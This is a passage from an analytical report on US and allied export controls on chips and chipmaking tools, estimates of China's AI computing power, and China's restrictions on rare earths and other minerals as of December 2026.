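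That same month the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against a bill that does. He called it "exceptional" to explain his concerns directly to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). The Dutch government evidently wants to belong to the coalition but keep deciding for itself what it withholds.

Members of both parties introduced the bill, the MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would close the gap left by the overlay limits by covering DUV immersion machines more generally. The countrywide ban also covered tools that etch at very low temperatures until an amendment removed them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Under the original bill, the factories of five named Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) would also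 need a licence to get controlled tools, parts or servicing, which officials would normally refuse.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), officials would have 150 days to persuade each ally to adopt controls with "the same practical effect". They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking real steps to comply. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days and an extension of 60. If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, the latest possible deadline would be the end of August under the Senate version and the end of October under the House version. Both texts say that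 China could use the delay to stockpile machines.

Several provisions address problems that have troubled earlier coalitions. Washington could lift its controls on an ally that adopted its own, but would have to restore the U.S. controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had seriously weakened its version. The Senate text asks officials to consider rewards for allies as well as pressure. It also exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which would spare Samsung and SK Hynix a large loss. The House text does not direct the government to restrict American toolmakers more than their allied competitors, so the American companies would have less reason to lobby against it.

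The fixed deadline may be the most important change. In the earlier example, an ally joins only if it thinks the threat is at least 83% likely to be carried out. A president who values good relations, or wants a trade deal, can always drop a threat. A law that orders the Commerce Department to act makes that harder, although officials would still decide whether an ally's rules had the required effect.

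### The dispute in December 2026

The sponsors argue that allied companies are selling China products that American companies may not sell. China bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, predicts that Beijing will use them to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. In April, the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) cited ASML's reported plan to start shipping more advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. The sponsors believe that if a company keeps designing products to fall within the export limits, the limits should be tightened.

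The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach over Dutch exports. In answers to parliament in May, published as Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, the trade minister said each country is responsible for its own export law. Dutch and EU rules do not single out countries, and officials judge each application on its merits. A blanket ban on China would conflict with that approach, though the Dutch could achieve much the same result by refusing licences one by one.

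The Dutch government's language has since become sharper. In November it called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop the bill from passing. In Paris on 2 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise. French President Emmanuel Macron, speaking beside him, said Europe must show solidarity when a member comes under economic pressure, but did not mention the United States, according to 聯合新聞網's *美限制ASML銷陸 荷總理批：不明智*. The same report says the Dutch government would try to prevent the law from taking effect.

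The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than have them imposed. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that he privately asked ministers to be discreet to avoid provoking Washington. When European officials complained to the White House about the US export-control bill, it replied that the bill was Congress's idea. Pete Ricketts, the lead sponsor in the Senate, has refused changes that would protect European industry.

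ASML could also lose $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing, or up to $9 billion if it lost all its sales in China, according to estimates reported by IO+. Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan depend on China even more than ASML does. China has also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions, so ASML could be unable to obey both China and the country imposing the sanctions.

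Some American opponents accept the aim but want to leave the choice to the president. Amuse on X argues that a negotiator is weaker if Congress has already decided which offers he may accept, and says the Dutch decision to align with US controls in September 2024 proves that flexibility works. But the Dutch aligned only after Washington had imposed its own controls on their machines, which partly supports the other side.

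As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence package. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules so that companies could repair restricted machines with American permission. Congress had not yet released the final text, and news reports disagreed about whether allies would get 150 days or eight months. The defence package nearly always passes, though Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* describes disputes over military cooperation with Israel that could delay it.

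Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If Congress has passed the package by then, Trump could veto all of it but could no longer trade away only the part about ASML.

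## How much computing power has the withholding denied China?

The allies' restrictions matter only if China ends up with less computing power than it would otherwise have. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies probably had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world total. More than a third of that was in data centres outside China, and smugglers had brought in a quarter to a third of the rest. China is still short of chips, but estimates of the shortage depend on rough guesses about smuggling, rental and what Chinese companies would have bought in a free market.

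### An account by source

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026) adds up chips from four sources. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only smuggling and gives a higher figure. Both counts run to about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
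| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Power rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Total (with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure) | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Many of these imports came through gaps in the early rules. The October 2022 limits applied to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold China about 237,500 of the modified chips in the year before Washington closed the gap. It then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, and sold China roughly 1.5 million H20s.

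Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents in the account, because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. The speed of running a finished model also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. The account therefore understates China's capacity to run them.

For Chinese chips, ChinaTalk used company reports and Epoch AI's data, and assumed that the chips perform as advertised, which few outsiders have been able to check. Huawei made more than three quarters of the total.

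A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the computing power that China's models would need and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk still trusts the total only to within a factor of ten. One reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit calculations, as is usual in China, that equals about 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million.

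### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling using evidence from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up publicly alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About 90% of that total comes from two cases: a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has far fewer chips than it imported. Epoch AI reduced the total because many of the allegations remain unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling becomes publicly known.

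Epoch AI made its estimate at the Chinese end by multiplying the number of sellers journalists had found by the volume each seemed to handle, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The median estimate was 530,000 from the export end and 700,000 from the Chinese end. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because they draw on some of the same press reports.

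One new case can change such estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro indictment.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a check that uses customs records instead of indictments or journalists' reports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the two big cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. This figure can't simply be added to the total, because customs records can disagree for innocent reasons and some of these servers may already be on Epoch AI's list. But such a large gap in trade with one country makes a total far below 290,000 hard to believe.

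Smugglers moved about two thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as much computing power, because newer chips made up a much larger share of the trade. American investigators have since disrupted several large operations, and nobody has published an estimate for 2026.

### Power rented abroad

Rented computing power is the largest and least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk started with clusters abroad that Chinese companies built or reportedly use. The most important is a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia. It then added ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered deals.

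*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead starts by estimating how many chips China could be renting. It takes the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the capacity set aside for leading American AI developers, which leaves about 9 million. ChinaTalk's figure would be 11% of that, which is plausible but hard to confirm because cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

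By ChinaTalk's central figures, rented computing power makes up 36% of China's total. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected in October 2026 that the share could be about a third at the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The share falls to 18% if rental is at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range and smuggling is at the top, and rises to 54% if the reverse is true. Estimates differ because nobody knows how much computing power China rents or how much it has from other sources.

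Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way, because of the delay in sending data between countries. But during training, chips exchange data mainly with others in the same data centre, so a delay in reaching an engineer in Beijing matters little.

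### How large is the shortfall?

Calculating how much computing power the controls have denied China requires guessing how much it would have bought without them. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted destinations had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had bought the same share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would have had 4 to 5 million.

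| China's share of world sales without controls | Computing power it would have had | Shortfall, counting rented power | Shortfall, counting only chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 million | 5% | 39% |
| 20% | 4 million | 29% | 55% |
| 25% | 5 million | 43% | 64% |

The 15% row is included because China might not have kept pace with the American spending boom even without the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their low revenue may be partly a result of having too few chips, so any of the three rows could show the true shortfall. In all three, renting computing power abroad has offset much of the controls' effect.

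### What limits China's own chipmaking?

China could close the gap by making more chips, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Institute for Progress gives an even lower estimate of Huawei's output, 1–2% of Nvidia's, according to written evidence on the Hudson Institute's website by a supporter of the controls.

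One constraint is factory capacity. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with DUV machines, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. Output can grow only because the machines China bought before each new restriction still work, but they need spare parts and servicing.

The leak from TSMC also gave Huawei a large stock of *dies*, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. In 2025 CSIS reported, citing government officials, that Huawei had received more than 2 million. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910B chips, which use one die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use two. These chips need 1.9 million dies in total, so the TSMC stock could have supplied them all. SMIC also made some of the dies, but a large part of the computing power counted as Chinese may come from Taiwan. Huawei cannot count on getting another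 such stock.

Memory is now the tightest constraint, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and China's own producers are only starting to mass-produce it. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei could produce 50% more in 2028 than in 2026 and still drop from 4% of Nvidia's output to 1%.

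Software also makes it harder to switch to Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their programming tools as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, delayed a new model because it was using Huawei chips, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. DeepSeek also ran its existing models mostly on Western hardware.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

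Until late 2026, Washington did little to stop Chinese companies renting chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register.

Suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, and any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for small projects but not for training a leading model, which takes at least 10,000 GPUs.

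Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected sites to rent a million H100-equivalents without a licence. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

To curb smuggling, the rule also requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that reports its shipments. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries, which could prevent another leak like the one at TSMC.

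Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", a weaker threat to an operator that needs no more American chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, so it could still approve large rentals.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS will have to find out what Chinese tenants use them for. Chips that never leave the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese companies probably rent some of those too.

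BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since October 2023, but lawyers are sceptical. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China but did not mention renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's position contestable. If BIS is right, many data-centre operators could face penalties for past rentals, which gives them a reason to drop Chinese customers before the deadline.

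### How companies and lenders have responded

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent would now take longer to train its next AI model, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Alibaba said the next day that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the effects.

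Smaller developers may be more exposed. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. These admissions are worth taking seriously because the companies also want to reassure investors, though they have some interest in blaming Washington for delays.

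Lenders also have to consider the rule, because a data centre that loses its Chinese tenants may struggle to repay its debts. In *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm Katten advises anyone who finances data centres abroad to check who owns or controls the customers. Banks could therefore end up enforcing the rule in places that American inspectors rarely visit.

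China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and promised to take "necessary steps", according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

### Chips that Beijing turned away

Part of China's shortage is its own government's choice. In autumn 2025, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two chips Nvidia designed for China. The Institute for Progress says the ban was ostensibly meant to promote Chinese alternatives. After Washington decided to license the more powerful H200, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents in January 2026 that the chip could not enter the country. A few months later, ChinaTalk found that H200 orders were still in "regulatory limbo".

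An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so withholding 100,000 H200s denies China 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than all the chips that ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head.

China has reasons to refuse imported chips even when it is short of them. Any one Chinese company does best by buying the most powerful chip available, but if they all do, Chinese chipmakers lose the sales they need to improve. The government can solve this problem by banning imports, which also avoids dependence on a supplier that could cut China off again.

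But turning away H200s does little to help Chinese chipmakers in the short run. The policy guarantees them customers, when they already have more orders than they can fill, and does little to get Huawei more memory or SMIC more machines. Beijing could accept the loss of computing power partly because Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad, and the November rule makes that loss considerably larger.

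### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

The controls have brought Chinese chipmakers more money. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. The Straits Times reports that the company is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts and plan to spend more on chips of their own design. In September Alibaba announced the Zhenwu V900, a chip its chief executive called the most powerful in China.

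More money has not yet removed the limits on China's chip production. If Huawei can't get foreign memory, Epoch AI expects its output to fall further behind Nvidia's until at least 2028. China's output should be catching up if the controls were speeding up its chipmaking enough to offset the harm they do. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues on similar grounds that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls.

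The controls can hold China back at first and still help its chip industry later. For the next two years or so, the evidence that they hold China back is much stronger, because its chipmakers can't quickly replace missing tools and memory. Over ten years, the extra orders for Chinese chipmakers could fund the factories and build the experience that China now lacks. It is hard to say how much of that growth would be due to the controls, since Beijing was subsidising a domestic chip industry before they began. South Korean chipmakers never went back to buying most of their hydrogen fluoride from Japan, and Nvidia's Chinese customers may not return either.

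China's largest AI data centres are still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

If the shortage is hurting Chinese AI developers, their models should lag behind American ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by four months. That is a short lag for a country with about a seventh of America's computing power. The earlier formula for catching up through efficiency predicts a lag of 10 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and still six months if they improve fiftyfold.

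Chinese developers trained many of these models on rented or smuggled American chips, so a small gap does not prove that chips matter little. They also learn from the methods and models that American developers publish, and might lose some of that help if the Americans slowed down.

The comparison has other flaws. Some Chinese models are closed, and American companies have stronger models they have not released. A benchmark also doesn't measure how many copies of a model China has the chips to run.

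The gap does not yet reflect the November rule either. Many of the models that Chinese companies release in early 2027 will have finished most of their training before 17 February, when data centres abroad must have a licence to keep serving those companies.

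## What has China gained by withholding rare earths and other minerals?

China has to buy its best AI chips from abroad, but it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms makers need. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of these minerals in response to American chip controls and tariffs, and since late 2025 it has also used such restrictions against Japan. The United States has dropped or delayed several measures, at least partly because of the restrictions, but Japan has so far conceded nothing.

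### Why refining matters more than mining

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Most are fairly common but occur in such low concentrations that miners must dig up a lot of rock to get a little metal. Their most important use is in permanent magnets for electric cars, wind turbines, phones and missiles. These magnets consist largely of iron and neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them working at high temperatures. Another rare earth, yttrium, protects turbine blades from heat and coats parts of chipmaking machines.

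Rare earths occur together and are chemically so similar that refiners need hundreds of repeated steps to separate them. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets but refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in The National. A country that opens its own mine may therefore still have to send the ore to China for refining. Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii* reports that China also makes 94% of the world's permanent magnets.

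Like Congo with cobalt, China can withhold these metals without another government's agreement. But it must control its own companies and stop smuggling, and high prices abroad make that harder. In October 2026 yttrium oxide cost $1,150 a kilogram outside China and about $9 inside, according to Realtid's *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall*. At those prices, a smuggler could sell it abroad for more than 120 times the domestic price.

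### The 2010 dispute with Japan

In September 2010, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up rare earth shipments to Japan. At the time, China mined about 97% of the world's supply. Beijing denied there was an embargo, but traders complained of delays until late November.

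It is still unclear whether the Chinese government ordered a ban. In 2013, Amy King and Shiro Armstrong of the Australian National University checked Japanese port records and found no uniform fall in imports from China. China had also cut its export quota for all countries in July, two months before the collision, so buyers would have faced a shortage anyway. The minerals are very unlikely to have been the main reason Japan released the captain on 24 September. Japan did so within days of the first reports of a ban, when its companies still had stocks, and China had meanwhile detained four Japanese businessmen and suspended high-level contacts.

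Prices of many rare earths rose roughly tenfold between early 2010 and the summer of 2011, then fell most of the way back over the next two years. The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes use the episode to argue that markets can adjust even when one country has a near-monopoly. Some Chinese exporters avoided the export quota by shipping lightly processed alloys that it did not cover, and others smuggled. Oil refiners used less lanthanum in their catalysts, and magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium.

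New supply took longer. Japan's state minerals agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million in loans and equity into Lynas, an Australian miner, which began refining in Malaysia around the end of 2012. The American company Molycorp reopened a mine in California but went bankrupt in 2015, after prices had fallen. China abolished its quotas that year because the World Trade Organization had ruled against them.

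Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to around 60%. But it still depends on China for more than 80% of its demand for heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium, according to an analyst quoted in Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%*. Japan's new suppliers had mostly replaced Chinese supplies of the metals that were easiest to find elsewhere.

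### The controls since 2023

In July 2023, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and infrared optics. The announcement came days after the Dutch government published its limits on ASML's machines. China announced a similar rule for graphite, a battery material, in October, and it took effect in December. Graphite exports to Japan fell by 42% that month, but The Japan News' *China’s Drastic Reduction in Graphite Exports to Japan* (2024) attributes the drop to stockpiling after the October announcement.

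In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to President Trump's new tariffs by requiring licences to export seven medium and heavy rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. Total rare earth exports fell by only 15.6% that month, but shipments of the seven had practically stopped, as Lv and Jackson report in *China's export controls see April rare earth shipments tumble on month*. Ford had to close its Chicago car plant for lack of magnets, and other carmakers in the United States and Europe stopped production for a time.

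The broadest rules, which came on 9 October 2025, added five more rare earths, refining equipment and battery materials to the controls. They also required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. This requirement closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule.

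Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. It paused some of China's controls and left others in place.

| Began | Control | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, all countries | In force |
| December 2023 | Licences for some graphite, all countries | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter graphite checks | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
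| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use goods for US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, all countries | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, refining equipment, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use goods for Japanese military purposes | In force |

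On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls for two months. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, also for two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted by VOA, describes the later extension as a pause in the measures aimed at the United States, not "an elimination of China's export-control regime". Buyers who benefit from the pause still need licences, which Chinese officials can delay without announcing anything.

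The two governments seem to have understood the truce differently. Trump said after Busan that all the rare earths had been settled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would flow as freely as before 4 April, according to Geo News' *China rare earths deal will 'hopefully' be done by Thanksgiving, says Bessent* (2025). But the April licences were never part of the deal, as Prins notes in *Trump-Xi Summit*.

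By May 2026, exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium were at 41% to 49% of their level in the year before the controls, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *China's rare earth grip persists despite Trump-Xi summit, BMI says*. With yttrium exports at 42%, the price formula used earlier predicts that its price would roughly triple if demand has an elasticity of 0.3 and nobody else supplies any, but the price outside China has risen 179-fold in two years. The formula is inaccurate for cuts this deep, and buyers have probably hoarded yttrium too.

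### What Washington gave in return

China's December 2024 ban brought it no identifiable gain. The Biden administration kept its export controls on memory chips and added more chip restrictions the following month.

China gained more by requiring export licences for rare earths in April 2025. By mid-April the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods. In May it cut them to 30% in return for China cutting its own tariffs and promising to relax other countermeasures. Falling share prices and worried American retailers also pushed Trump towards that deal, so the minerals were only part of the reason for it. When rare earths stayed scarce, Washington stopped sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts to China. It lifted those restrictions after China agreed in June to speed up licences. China gained little from that exchange, which only removed penalties the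 United States had imposed over the minerals.

In July 2025 the administration also let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, after blocking the sales in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had put this "in the trade deal with the magnets". His statement is unusually direct evidence that withholding minerals loosened a control on AI chips. But Nvidia had also been lobbying for the decision, and Beijing banned purchases of the H20 a few months later.

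The October rules led Trump to threaten a further 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. At Busan, the United States dropped the threats and reduced its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. It also delayed for a year the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned by half or more. China suspended its October controls and promised to buy soybeans and curb the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

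The dropped tariff threat shouldn't count as a Chinese gain, because the October rules had provoked it. China's promises on soybeans and fentanyl help explain the lower tariff. China's clearest success is the delay of the Affiliates Rule, which Washington had issued on security grounds less than two weeks before the October controls. China obtained the delay mainly by pausing controls that had barely begun, while keeping the April licence requirements that were causing most of the damage.

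China has not obtained everything it wants. Trump continued to refuse sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the allied controls on chipmaking tools remained. Washington cleared the H200 for sale less than six weeks after Busan, but Chinese officials then kept it out of the country, so Beijing probably had not demanded it.

The bargain had weakened by late 2026. In October Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that some of the rare earths China had promised were arriving, but not at the agreed volume or pace. On 6 November he and Bessent told China to keep its promise, according to The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*. When China extended its suspension three days later, the United States extended 178 tariff exemptions for Chinese goods and a pause in its action against Chinese shipping. A week after that, the United States restricted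 Chinese companies' access to AI chips in data centres abroad. China promised countermeasures but still extended the gallium suspension. The next day the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

Fear of losing Chinese minerals may have stopped Washington from imposing other chip controls in 2026, but it did not prevent the November rule, even though the truce was due to expire within weeks.

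### Nexperia and the supply of basic chips

China has also withheld very simple finished chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes cheap chips that control airbags, lights and power in cars. It produces most of its wafers in Europe, but more than 70% of its chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging (Tan 2026, *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*).

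Wingtech had been on a US restricted list since December 2024, and in September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a Cold War emergency law to take control of Nexperia. The government denied acting under American pressure, but according to court documents, officials had told Nexperia that it might be exempted from the US list if it removed its Chinese chief executive. China then stopped Nexperia's products from leaving the country.

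By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close. The parts cost very little, but carmakers could not quickly replace them because substitutes must meet strict reliability standards. China eased the ban from 1 November, just after Busan, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention later that month. Carmakers did not find a workaround for the shortage until January 2026.

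China made the Dutch government back down in under two months, but Wingtech did not get Nexperia back. A Dutch court has stripped Wingtech of control. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026. Nexperia's Chinese plants no longer take orders from the Netherlands and are finding Chinese suppliers of wafers. In November 2026 the Dutch company sued Wingtech for damages, which Wingtech puts at $2 billion, according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

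Tan argues that the United States and its allies should answer such cuts together, by withholding goods that China cannot replace, such as machine tools and aircraft parts. If they all kept to the threat, China would risk losing several suppliers by cutting off one country. The buyers would therefore need the kind of agreement that has proved so hard for sellers. At Busan, Trump negotiated directly with Xi, without the Netherlands.

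### Japan in 2026

In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which might allow its forces to respond. China demanded that she retract the remark. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports to Japan of dual-use (civilian and military) goods for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's armed forces. By July, China had put 40 Japanese companies and institutions, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric, on its list of banned recipients, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

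In practice the restrictions have reached civilian buyers too. China exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan in the first half of 2026. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%*, its yttrium exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, while its total yttrium exports fell by only 26%, to 934 tonnes. These figures imply that other countries received about 540 tonnes more than a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) found that China has kept exporting light rare earths to Japan.

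Japan seems to have obtained some yttrium by other routes. Its customs recorded imports of 204 tonnes in the first half of 2026, down 74% but far more than China reported sending. The two countries may be counting different products, and some of the yttrium may have come from refiners elsewhere or from buyers who resold Chinese material. China has threatened to punish companies of any nationality that break the ban, and in May it detained two employees of the Fuji Electric group on suspicion of trying to take rare earth products out of the country.

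The damage to Japan's economy has been hard to see so far. More than two thirds of the nearly 200 company filings that mentioned rare earths in May and June warned of actual or possible harm, according to Reuters' *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*. But two of those companies, Citizen Watch and Omron, said China's controls had not yet significantly affected production or earnings. Companies have been drawing on inventories and recycling more. Scrap now provides about 70% of the tungsten Mitsubishi Materials processes.

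Economists disagree widely about how vulnerable Japan is. According to Asia Financial's *Japan Says China's Dual-Use Export Ban is 'Unacceptable'*, Takahide Kiuchi of Nomura Research Institute estimated that a three-month halt in rare earths like that of 2010 would cost Japan 0.11% of annual GDP, and a year-long halt 0.43%. Takeshi Higashifukasawa of Mizuho Research Institute puts the cost of the 2010 restrictions at about 0.9%, eight times Kiuchi's three-month estimate. The lower estimate fits better with doubts about how much trade stopped in 2010. A yttrium shortage could still cause serious trouble. The Financial Times reported in October that Japan might run out within months, though the Japanese government denied this.

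Takaichi has refused to retract the remark, so the restrictions have so far failed as coercion. Beijing also says they are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", which is a goal of denial rather than coercion. But Japan has less reason to apologise if China would withhold the minerals from Japanese arms makers anyway.

American manufacturers use Japanese parts that contain yttrium, so the United States has asked China to send more yttrium to Japan. It has also warned that it may limit exports of jet engines to the Chinese aircraft maker Comac.

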